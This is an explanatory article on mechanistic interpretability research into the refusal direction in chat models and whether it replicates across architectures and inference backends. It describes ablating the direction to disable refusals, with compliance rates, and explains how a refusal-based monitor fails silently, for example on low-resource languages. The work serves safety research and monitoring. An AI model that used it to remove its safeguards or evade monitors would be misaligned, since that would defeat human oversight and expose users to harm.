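# Testing whether refusal mechanisms replicate across model architectures and inference backends

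## What a refusal mechanism is and why one model is not enough

A refusal mechanism is the internal computation that causes a language model to decline a request. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones by adjusting their weights, the billions of numbers that make up each model. In 2024, a group of researchers reported finding a pattern of internal activity that accounts for a large part of this refusal behaviour. When they added the pattern, the model refused harmless requests, and when they removed it, the model answered harmful ones. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

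A developer who can detect refusal inside a model could in principle also detect when it is missing, which would be useful for monitoring. But a pattern found in one model may not exist in another, and it may look different when different software runs the same model. Researchers therefore have to repeat the tests across architectures (the kinds of computation that models perform) and inference backends (the software that runs trained models).

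### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation, and special markers that the chat format inserts to show things such as where the user's message ends. It represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most chat models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two components. The attention component carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect the whole request. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The values these components produce for a given prompt are the model's activations, which change from prompt to prompt while the model's weights stay the same.

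Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running vector at that token position, and this running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe layer ℓ with two equations, which omit the normalisation steps:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

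Here h(ℓ−1) is the residual stream that enters the layer and h(ℓ) is the one that leaves it, so h(ℓ) equals the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything the components up to layer ℓ have added. This makes the residual stream convenient to study, because a researcher can read it at any layer or add a vector to it, and the later layers then compute from the altered total. The exact place where the researcher reads or changes an activation is called the hook point.

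### Estimating the refusal direction

A refusal direction is a vector in this space of activations whose presence raises, and whose absence lowers, the chance of refusal. The usual way to estimate one is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

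r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Suppose activations had only two entries, and averaged (3, 1) over the harmful prompts and (1, 1) over the harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0). Anything the two sets share, such as the language or the chat format, is in both averages and cancels, which leaves only what differs between the sets on average.

If the harmful prompts are also longer or blunter than the harmless ones, or cover different subjects, r will include those differences too. The subtraction therefore yields only a candidate, and researchers must intervene on the running model to show that it is related to refusal.

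The token position matters too. Researchers commonly read the activation at the markers that follow the user's message, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer.

### The 2024 study and its two causal tests

The finding comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi and Gemma families and two generations of Llama. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless prompts from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each chat-template token after the user's message. They then used a separate set of prompts to pick one of these vectors.

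They then ran two causal tests. In the first, called steering, they added the direction to the residual stream while the model processed harmless instructions. The models began to refuse requests they would normally have answered, which shows that the direction is enough to cause refusal. In the second, called ablation, they removed the component of the activations along the direction while the model processed harmful instructions. Refusals fell sharply, which shows that refusal of harmful requests depends on the direction. Both effects appeared in all 13 models.

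Arditi and colleagues plot the rates from these two tests as bars and do not tabulate them, so someone who repeats the study can check for the same clear pattern but not for exact figures. They do give exact rates for models with the direction removed from the weights, tested on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. With their default system prompts, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the requests and Llama-2 7B with only 22.6%. Llama-2's default prompt includes lengthy instructions about safety. Without a system prompt, the rates were 74.8% for Qwen and 79.9% for Llama-2. A researcher who had tested only Llama-2 with its default prompt would have greatly underestimated the direction's effect.

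The position of the most effective direction also differs between models. In Qwen 1.8B it came from layer 15 of 24, at the last token of the prompt; in Llama-3 8B it came from layer 12 of 32, five tokens from the end. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) distinguishes several ways a mechanism can correspond across models, including in its function and its position. A claim about one kind of correspondence need not hold for another. Arditi and colleagues showed a correspondence of function across 13 models, but a layer number copied from one model to another would be close to useless.

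"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" warns that its result may not hold for untested models, particularly larger and proprietary ones. It presents its extraction method as proof that a refusal direction exists and does not claim that the method is the best one. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. The vector may represent refusal itself or a related concept, such as danger.

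Later work has complicated the single-direction account. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) cites studies that describe refusal as a cone of many directions and that separate a signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal. Barez and colleagues make the general point that a direction can steer refusal without being its only or complete representation.

### How narrow the evidence base is

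The 13 models cover several model families but only one architecture, the dense transformer, so how varied they are depends on what counts as a different kind of model. An architecture is the kind of computation a model performs. In a dense transformer, every token passes through all of the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through a few of many alternative sub-networks. A state-space model replaces attention with a recurrence, which updates a compact state token by token, and a hybrid model combines state-space layers with attention. A model family is a narrower category, made up of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, such as Llama or Qwen.

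The wider field has the same imbalance. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of research had concentrated on just three groups of models: convolutional image networks, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. They call these groups "model families", a much broader use of the term than the one above, and by their classification every model in the 2024 refusal study belongs to the GPT group. They also distinguish between whether a method still works on a new architecture and whether the conclusions still hold. For methods, they cite some encouraging cases, including techniques that moved from transformers to state-space models. For conclusions, they argue that the field has little means of telling which observations are specific to transformers and which are general, because most researchers look only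 at transformers.

Tools are part of the reason, because many interpretability researchers work in TransformerLens, a library that rebuilds a model so that its intermediate activations can be inspected. If the library does not support a model, researchers have to do extra work before they can measure anything. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for tracing which components of a model produce a behaviour, includes a cross-family study of six families chosen to span the variation that TransformerLens supports. All six models are dense transformers with fewer than three billion parameters.

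### The software that runs the model

A trained model is a file of weights and a description of how to combine them. An inference backend is the software that loads the file and does the arithmetic. Hugging Face transformers, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are examples, and a popular open model usually runs on several of them.

Research papers often use a different backend from the one that serves the model to users, because the two uses have different requirements. A researcher wants to stop at any layer, copy out a vector, change it, and resume the computation, and speed is secondary. A company that serves thousands of users at once wants as many tokens per second as its hardware can deliver, so serving software processes many requests together and merges consecutive operations into one. After such a merge, an intermediate value that the researcher relied on may never exist as a separate object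 in memory. Software for personal computers often also stores the weights at lower precision.

Arditi and colleagues used several of these tools in one project: TransformerLens for exploration, and Hugging Face transformers and vLLM in their experimental pipeline. This is common practice, and it relies on the assumption that a result from one backend describes the model in another. The backends in theory compute the same function, but they round differently and carry out operations in a different order, which shifts activations slightly and can affect how often a model refuses.

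### What each kind of failure would do to a monitor

A hypothetical monitor shows why replication matters. For every incoming prompt, it reads the residual stream h at one hook point and computes a score, r̂ · h, where r̂ is the refusal direction r scaled to length one. A score above some threshold τ counts as a sign that the model is treating the prompt as one to refuse. If the model answers anyway, the monitor alerts a human, since something may have interfered with the refusal. The developer has estimated r and chosen τ on one model, in one backend. The finding behind the monitor could be specific to that model's architecture, training recipe or software stack, and each possibility would break the monitor in a different way.

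If the finding holds for only one architecture, the monitor's whole design may not work on others. A state-space or mixture-of-experts model might have no single direction with both causal effects, or might have one only at a different hook point. The developer would have to repeat the search and the causal tests from the start, and might still end up without a monitor. This failure is likely to show early, though, because models of different designs often have residual streams of different widths, and a program that multiplies two vectors of unequal length stops with an error.

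When a developer retrains a model without changing its architecture, the old direction still has the right length and the monitor still runs, but its scores may no longer mean anything. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives some idea of how training can matter. It covers models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer, including versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B that DeepSeek retrained for reasoning. On 487 test prompts, the Llama model refused 38.7% of the time. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt, the usual place, lowered the rate to 10.1%, while ablating one taken from the chain of thought lowered it to 0.4%. The choice hardly mattered for the Qwen model, whose rate fell from 29.8% to 4.1% with one direction and 3.9% with the other. The study counts unfinished answers as refusals, which makes the exact rates less certain, but a gap as wide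 as the Llama model's would be a problem for any monitor that uses only the end of the prompt.

Ordinary dense transformers from different developers also differ. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the refusal direction to study why models decline open-ended questions about hazardous topics but answer the same questions in multiple-choice form. The study runs both causal tests as a sanity check, and both give the expected results. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations on the refused open-ended questions align more closely with the direction than activations on the multiple-choice versions do. In Qwen3-8B the ordering is the same, but the differences are almost zero, and the result is only suggestive because it is based on few refused questions.

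*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a contrast in the opposite direction. It uses factual questions, where refusing means declining to guess, and tests whether the refusal signal accounts for everything a simple classifier can read from the activations about how an answer will turn out. It does in Qwen3, but in Llama 3.2 3B refusal explains only about 17% of the classifier's advantage over a baseline that sees only the prompt text. Qwen declined far fewer of these questions than Llama did, so its result is based on less data. Still, either study would have reached a different conclusion if it had tested only one model.

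Changing the backend seems the least risky change because the weights stay the same and the direction should still work, but the threshold is more fragile. A prompt that scores just above τ in the research software can score just below it in the serving software, and a monitor matters most for these borderline prompts. Engineers can also attach the monitor to the wrong hook point, for example after a normalisation step instead of before it, which makes every score wrong. Both problems are easy to fix once someone notices them, for example by choosing a new threshold or moving the hook.

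It is hard to notice when these tools stop working, because they tend to fail silently. Barez and colleagues observe that a steering vector that has stopped working has no effect but raises no error. A low score from the monitor is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that a prompt is harmless or that the monitor has missed the harm. Ifebi and colleagues translated harmful requests into 17 other languages and tested three models. The Llama model complied with about 8% of the requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, and with over 70% in languages with less training data. For a middle group that included Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still recognise the harmful prompts from the activations (its score was at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the activations often fell below the threshold along the refusal direction, so the monitor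 would not have flagged those prompts. The experiment varied only the language, not the architecture or backend, but a direction that failed to carry over to a new model or backend could also leave harmful prompts unflagged.

### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means repeating a study with the same model and method to see whether the same result appears. Replication means testing the same claim on a new model, backend or dataset. Running an already tested model in a second backend therefore counts as replication, even though the weights are unchanged.

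The online post *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* reproduces the refusal direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat, one of the 13 original models. It estimates the direction at each layer. The estimates vary a good deal in the early layers and settle from about layer 14. The most effective one came from layer 15, which Arditi and colleagues had also selected for that model. With this direction removed, the model complied with about 91% of the harmful test requests and lost around 1% on general benchmarks, which suggests that the intervention had not simply damaged it.

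Leung (2026) calls his experiment in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* a reproduction, but under these definitions it is a small replication, because he tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a later model that the 2024 study did not include. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts that were not used to estimate it, and adding the direction raised refusal of harmless ones. As a control, he removed a random vector of matched size, which did not lower refusal. Without this control, a drop in refusals might only show that any disturbance of that size disrupts the model's behavior.

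A failed reproduction casts doubt on the original result or on the way someone repeated it, but a failed replication can leave the original result standing. The researcher then has to work out which change caused the failure. A test can also produce no result, as when Leung started with a different model, Gemma 3 1B, and could not run the test on it. His attempt is not evidence for or against Gemma having a refusal direction.

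## Stating the claim and choosing the models

The statement "refusal works the same way in other models" contains several claims, and some may hold for a new model while others don't. Researchers therefore need to state each claim separately and decide beforehand what result would refute it. They also need to choose models whose differences they can interpret.

### Claims that can fail separately

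The weakest claim is that harmful and harmless prompts are linearly separable in the model's activations, meaning that a classifier can tell them apart using a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. The claim fails if the classifier does no better than chance on new prompts, whichever layer's activations it uses. A high score means little if a classifier given only the prompts' length or vocabulary does as well.

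Separability is also evidence of harmfulness more than of refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Ifebi and colleagues, found a harmfulness signal at the user's instruction and a separate refusal signal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, suppressed the refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A classifier could therefore score well on a model that had stopped refusing.

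A stronger claim is that a direction causes refusal. This claim fails if adding and removing the direction change the refusal rate no more than control directions of the same size do. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tests causation separately from separability. It first tests whether a classifier trained on one type of refusal works on another, then steers the models, using random vectors as controls.

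One can also claim that removing a single direction eliminates most refusals and leaves the model's text coherent. This claim fails if every candidate direction, when removed, either leaves most refusals in place or makes the text incoherent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports this failure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one taken from the end of the chain of thought reversed none. Removing a third direction, averaged over the chain of thought, stopped refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. These are only three of the possible directions, so the usual methods of finding a direction may have missed one that works.

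*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes geometrically distinct directions with similar effects on behaviour. This is a problem for the claim that the refusal direction is unique, but not for the claim that a single direction is enough.

The next claim, about location, is that the direction sits at a comparable depth in different models, or that the same kind of component produces it. In the 2024 study, the best direction came from 63% of the way through the layers of Qwen 1.8B and 38% of the way through those of Llama-3 8B. The researcher has to decide in advance how close two depths must be to count as comparable. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the depth version is already false for these two models. The component version is false if attention produces the refusal signal in one model and the MLPs produce it in another.

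Finally, two models might share the refusal direction up to a rotation, which turns all of one model's vectors together and preserves the angles between them. The numbering of entries in an activation vector is arbitrary, so two models could represent refusal in the same way and still have vectors that look unrelated. To test the claim, a researcher fits a rotation on unrelated text, applies it to the first model's refusal direction and uses the result in the second model. The claim fails if the rotated direction affects refusal no more than a rotated random direction does. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports success with a direction mapped from a transformer into a state-space model.

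### What counts as the same mechanism

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, which are ways in which a component of one model can match a component of another. Each gives a different question about refusal:

| Axis | What has to match | Applied to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the component does | Does a direction in each model pass both causal tests? |
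| Positional | The layer, in absolute or relative terms | Does the best direction come from a similar depth, and from a similar token position? |
| Developmental | The point in training when it appears | Does the direction form at a similar stage of safety training? |
| Relational | Its connections to other components | Does a harmfulness signal at the instruction drive the refusal signal in both models? |
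| Configurational | Its geometry in weight or activation space | Does the direction make similar angles with related ones, such as danger, or match after a rotation? |

Trott treats function as the minimal standard and probably the only necessary one. The developmental question is the hardest to study because it requires copies of the model saved during training, which developers seldom publish.

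Trott also tested two of the axes on a much simpler mechanism, attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention component) that attend to the previous token. The models came from the Pythia suite, whose developers trained each size several times from different random starting weights. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

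Trott identified these heads by where they attend and did not test how they affect the output, but the result is still a useful baseline. If a component can change layers between two training runs of the same design on the same data, then finding refusal at different depths in Llama and Qwen does not show that their designs handle refusal differently.

### Confounding

A confounder is a second difference that accompanies the one under study, so either could explain the result. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial weights and its training data. For a chat model, the definition should also include the chat template and post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

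A Llama chat model and a chat model based on Mamba, a state-space design, usually differ in nearly all of these and often in size too. Suppose that removing a direction stops refusal in the Llama model but not in the Mamba model. Mamba's recurrence might be responsible. The Mamba model might also have had so little safety training that it rarely refused in the first place, or its template might put different tokens after the user's message, so that the researcher read the activations at a poor position. Comparing the two released models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

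The test prompts can also be a confounder. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated a study of whether a model recalls a fact it has learned or copies a false statement from the prompt that contradicts it. The original study had found that a few attention heads largely determined the outcome, and the replication confirmed this in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Rescaling two heads in GPT-2 raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening on the most influential heads raised it only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether more heads are involved in Llama or whether their method of finding the heads fails on that model.

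The GPT-2 result also depended on subject matter. Over half of the original prompts concerned cars or electronics, and many product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the company name that the model is supposed to recall. The intervention worked well on these topics and poorly on most others. A refusal direction estimated from harmful prompts on one topic may also work poorly on other topics.

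Dotsinski and colleagues also found that GPT-2 lacked the relevant factual knowledge for nearly half of the prompts meant for it, so they filtered the prompts separately for each model. That removed cases with no competition to study, but it left each model with a different test set. Refusal researchers can end up with the same problem if they keep only the harmful prompts that a model refuses before any intervention. They can reduce this problem by also reporting results on the prompts that every model refuses.

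### Three ways to choose models

One option is to test many unrelated models, as Arditi and colleagues did with 13. If an effect appears in all of them despite many differences in data, size and format, that is good evidence that it is general. If it is missing in a few, however, the researcher cannot tell which difference is responsible. Several related models, such as five Qwen models, also provide less evidence than the same number of models from separate developers.

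The two models in a matched pair differ in only one respect, so any difference in their results larger than the noise comes from that. To test the effect of fine-tuning, the pair can be two copies of one base model, fine-tuned in different ways, though the result may not hold for other base models. Matched pairs for architecture are much more expensive, because someone has to train both models from scratch on the same data.

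A full crossing combines every architecture with every training method. It can show whether a training method has the same effect in each architecture, which a single pair cannot. The number of models grows quickly, since three architectures and three methods require nine. The models also have to be similar enough for the same measurements to make sense in all of them, which pushes researchers towards familiar designs.

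### Crossing three models with three training objectives

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used this kind of crossed design in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with each of three objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) adds a written explanation of why a request is safe or harmful. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) teaches the model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other.

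Nguyen and colleagues describe their models as three architectures. The models differ in their numbers of layers and attention heads, but under the definitions used here they are all dense transformers from different families. The team left out mixture-of-experts models because an effect in one layer might come from any of many experts, and a newer Gemma model because its residual stream is non-standard.

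For each of the nine trained models, they estimated the refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared only versions of the same base model, which avoids the rotation problem because those versions started from identical weights.

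In all three families, training changed the refusal direction from that of the base model, and the change differed by objective. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. Part of the change followed the same pattern in every family.

Other results depended on the family. In Gemma, the three directions partly converged again in layers 13 to 21. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions did so, and in Llama the convergence was weakest. Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, measured the effect on refusal, and found that the components differed. Under SFT, the most influential component in Llama was an attention head that suppressed refusal, while under Ra-SFT it was an MLP that promoted it. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three objectives. Comparing the SFT versions of Llama and Qwen would therefore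 suggest that the families use different components, while comparing the Ra-SFT versions would show much less contrast.

The causal test also affected the two models differently. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the SFT version of Llama towards refusal, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero at a strength of 10. The SFT version of Gemma stayed above 50% at a strength of 20. Measuring refusal rates at one fixed strength would therefore mean comparing a model that still works with one that steering has broken.

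The crossed design still leaves other differences between the training objectives. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set was different and smaller (11,179 prompts against 20,000). Qwen3's thinking mode was on for Ra-SFT and off for the other objectives. In Ra-SFT models, the choice to refuse may also come later, after the written reasoning, which could move the refusal signal. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Ra-SFT Llama sometimes refused without visible reasoning and its directions followed the same pattern.

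The lack of repeated training runs is a more serious gap. Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so they could not measure how much two SFT runs with different seeds would differ. Resampling the prompts gave stable directions, with similarities above 0.9 in most cases, but that only rules out noise from the choice of prompts.

The outputs were also noisy. In two runs of the same Gemma model on the same hardware and library version, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance, even though the model always chose the most probable next token. Someone who found a 7% change between two backends could not attribute it to the backend without first repeating the run in one of them.

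Despite these gaps, the study makes comparisons of released models hard to interpret. If the training objective alone can change the direction and the components behind it, a difference between a released Llama model and a released Mamba model may have nothing to do with architecture.

### Reproducing a curve without the mechanism

A replication can also match the published result without confirming the mechanism. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Changing the model's internal representation of a rhyme word changed the rhyme only when they intervened at the line break before the line, several words before the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this finding on four small open models and divided it into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the model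 represents the planned word there.

The first claim held in all seven of Jacopin's test settings, and the graphs had the same single spike as the original. But the spike was in the wrong place, at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the model had to produce the rhyme. Intervening at the line break did not affect the rhyme. Random vectors also had their largest effect near the end of the prompt, though it was much smaller. The spike's position therefore mainly showed where any intervention most influences the next word.

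Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one Gemma setting, the inserted word became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

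Steering towards refusal has the same weakness. A vector added at the last token of the prompt could make the model begin with "I cannot" just by raising the probability of those words, without acting on the mechanism that normally produces refusals. The refusal rate would rise with the vector's strength whether or not that mechanism was involved. Removing the direction is a better test because it shows whether ordinary refusals depend on it. Intervening at an earlier position can also show whether the effect lasts beyond the next word.

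Jacopin describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". The open models were far smaller than Claude, and the relevant features were found by a different method, so planning might exist in larger models or in a form that these tools cannot detect. Jacopin lists each difference from the original protocol and states the smallest effect the study could have detected, which makes the negative result much easier to interpret. Jacopin also reports that changing the inference software lowered one main result from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights.

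### Changing the model and the backend together

In 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes notice and name a concept that he had added to their activations as a vector. At the best settings, they met all of his criteria in about 20% of trials. An independent researcher then tried the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and found no successes in 400 trials.

The replication used a model from a different developer, but it also ran the model in vLLM with eight-bit (FP8) weights because the full-precision version was too expensive. The researcher tentatively attributed the failure to differences in post-training but acknowledged that the reduced precision could have disrupted the activations. The code that added the vectors also differed, and the test covered only two concepts.

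At high strengths, the Llama model did name the concept, in text that was otherwise nonsense, so the null result can't be explained by the vectors failing to reach the computation. FP8 or the new code may still have narrowed the range of strengths at which the model could both name the concept and write coherently. The null result is evidence that this particular setup does not show introspection, but it cannot establish whether the model, the precision or the software is responsible.

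A smaller Llama model would have helped to separate the possible causes. The researcher could have run it at full precision and in FP8, with the same vectors and code, and checked whether its responses changed. Stable responses would make precision a less likely cause, though they would not prove that the 405B model behaves the same way.

### A design with six models and two backends

A small study of refusal could use the six models below. The first is a released chat model with a known result, and the other five are base models that the researcher fine-tunes on the same prompts with the same chat template. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, and the rest are dense transformers. Both backends run the weights at the same 16-bit precision.

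| Model | In Hugging Face transformers | In vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B Chat, as released | Reproduction: does the method find the published direction at layer 15? | Does a known result survive the change of backend? |
| Llama-3.1-8B with SFT | Reference point for the models below | Backend effect in a dense transformer |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Ra-SFT | Against Llama SFT: effect of the training objective | Does the difference between objectives survive? |
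| Qwen3-8B with SFT | Against Llama SFT: difference between two dense families | Is the backend effect similar in another family? |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B with SFT | Against Llama SFT: architecture and pre-training data combined | Backend effect in a state-space model |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B with Ra-SFT | Against Falcon-Mamba SFT: does the objective have the same effect as in Llama? | Does that answer survive the change of backend? |

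The researcher should run the first row before the rest, because if the method cannot find a direction that others have already found twice, a failure in the Mamba rows cannot be interpreted. The researcher should also run each cell twice to measure ordinary variation, and train the SFT version of Llama with a second random seed to see how much the seed alone moves the direction.

Comparisons within a row change only the backend, so they are the least confounded in the table. Comparisons between the Llama and Falcon-Mamba rows are weaker because the base models also differ in their pretraining data. The Qwen3 row gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If Falcon-Mamba differs from Llama no more than Qwen3 does, architecture isn't needed to explain the difference. If it differs much more, architecture is a plausible cause, but confirming that would require training two models from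 scratch on the same data.

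## Measuring refusal the same way in every model

To compare refusal across models, a researcher has to use the same procedure to choose the layer, token position and steering strength separately for each model. The same values can mean different things in different models, so copying them from one model to the next would not keep the measurement the same.

| Step | Same for every model | Found again for each model |
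|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Test prompts and minimum refusal rate | Refusal rates with no intervention |
| Formatting | Wording of the requests | Chat template |
| Estimation | Method, number of prompts, batching | The direction |
| Selection | Candidate positions and layers, selection rule | Best layer and position |
| Steering | Range of relative strengths | Typical activation size, and so the raw strength |
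| Controls | Kind and number of control directions | The control vectors |
| Scoring | Judges, coherence threshold, maximum answer length | The judges' accuracy on a sample of answers |

The researcher should settle the middle column before seeing any test results.

### Checking that there is refusal to measure

The researcher first runs each model on the harmful and harmless prompts with no intervention, because the baseline refusal rates limit how much change an intervention can show. Refusal of harmful requests cannot drop much in a model that seldom refuses them, and a model that already refuses many harmless requests has little room for that rate to increase.

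Leung required a model to refuse at least half of the harmful test prompts. Gemma 3 1B refused only about 40% of them, so he dropped it instead of lowering the threshold. His second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, refused all of the harmful prompts and 16% of the harmless ones, so he could test for both fewer refusals on harmful prompts and more refusals on harmless ones.

He had also written his criteria for success into the code before running either model. Each intervention had to change the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points from the baseline, and by at least 25 points more than a random direction did. Ablating the direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, while ablating a random direction left it at 100%. Adding the direction raised refusal of harmless prompts from 16% to 84%, while adding a random vector resulted in a rate of 9%. When he drew new prompts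 and estimated the direction again, the rates were 12% after ablating it and 94% after adding it.

Arditi and colleagues apply a similar check to individual prompts. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", to get P, and compute

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

which is positive when P is above one half. They then drop harmful prompts with a negative score and harmless prompts with a positive one. This requires no generated text, but it can make a model with weak safety training look as consistent as one with strong training. A study that filters prompts this way should also report the refusal rate before filtering.

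### Matching and splitting the prompts

Ideally, each harmful prompt has a harmless partner of similar length and wording, such as "How can I get into my neighbour's email account?" and "How can I get back into my own email account?" Taking the difference in means then cancels out the effects of subject and phrasing. Arditi and colleagues used unpaired prompts, taking the harmful ones from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so their two groups also differ in subject.

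Matching harmful and harmless prompts may matter less than one would expect. The researcher who reproduced the direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat suspected that unmatched prompts added noise, built a set of pairs that differed mainly in intent, and got similar results from both kinds of data. *RepBench* (2026) describes a stricter test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which replaced the specialised training prompts with the same number from seven other benchmarks and changed nothing else. On unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the refusal signal scored 0.9996 at separating harmful from harmless, against 1.0000 with the original data (0.5 is chance). However, a difference is hard to detect when scores are this close to perfect, and both models are dense transformers. Matched prompts take little enough effort that a study of a new architecture should use them anyway.

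The researcher also needs separate prompts for estimating directions, selecting one and testing it. A model with 32 layers and five candidate token positions has 160 candidate directions, and the top score among them on any one set of prompts is partly due to luck. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used 180 prompts of each kind for estimation, 100 for selection and 512 for testing, with no overlap.

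Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether steering settings chosen on one set of data also work on new data. He steered four models on seven behaviours, including refusal. He fixed every layer and strength before testing and did not replace settings that failed. Effects on the selection data predicted effects on the test data well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Side effects were less predictable. Of the settings chosen to lower general benchmark scores by at most one percentage point, only 37.5% both kept their effect and stayed within that limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. A claim that an intervention leaves the rest of the model intact therefore needs its own test data.

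### Chat templates and the last token

Every model gets the same requests in the chat format its developers used in training, so only the markers around the requests differ. A single shared format would put most of the models outside the conditions of their safety training. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a study of synthetic data generation, lists the formats of five popular models, which range from special header tokens to plain-text labels for the user and the assistant.

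The formats differ, so "the last token" is a different token in each family. For each family that Arditi and colleagues studied, the table shows what follows the user's message and the position of the best direction.

| Family | After the user's message | Position of the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | A closing instruction tag | Last token |
| Llama-3 | End-of-turn marker, assistant header, blank line | Fifth from last, the end-of-turn marker |
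| Gemma | End-of-turn marker, header with the word "model", line break | Last in 7B, second from last in 2B |
| Qwen | End marker, assistant header, line break | Last, the line break |
| Yi | Same as Qwen | Last in 34B, fifth from last in 6B |

The two Yi models use the same template but have different best positions, so the template alone does not determine the best position. The researcher should search all the template tokens after the message in every model, then report both the best token and its distance from the end. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) counts these tokens backwards from the end, so each one has the same index whatever the length of the prompt.

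### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

A researcher who measures at the last token of the user's message, instead of at the template tokens just after it, may measure a different concept. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first found that deleting those template tokens reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B. Some of the refusal therefore seems to depend on the template tokens.

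Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary prompts cannot show whether a signal tracks harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined harmful prompts that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the message, the activations of these prompts mostly resembled those of other prompts in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the last token of the template, they resembled those of prompts that had received the same type of response. This pattern appeared in all three models, although in Llama-2 the refusal signal became clear only in later layers.

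The team then estimated a harmfulness direction at the end of the message and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But steering Llama-3 with either one made it refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. Researchers therefore can't tell which direction they have found just by checking whether steering with it causes refusal.

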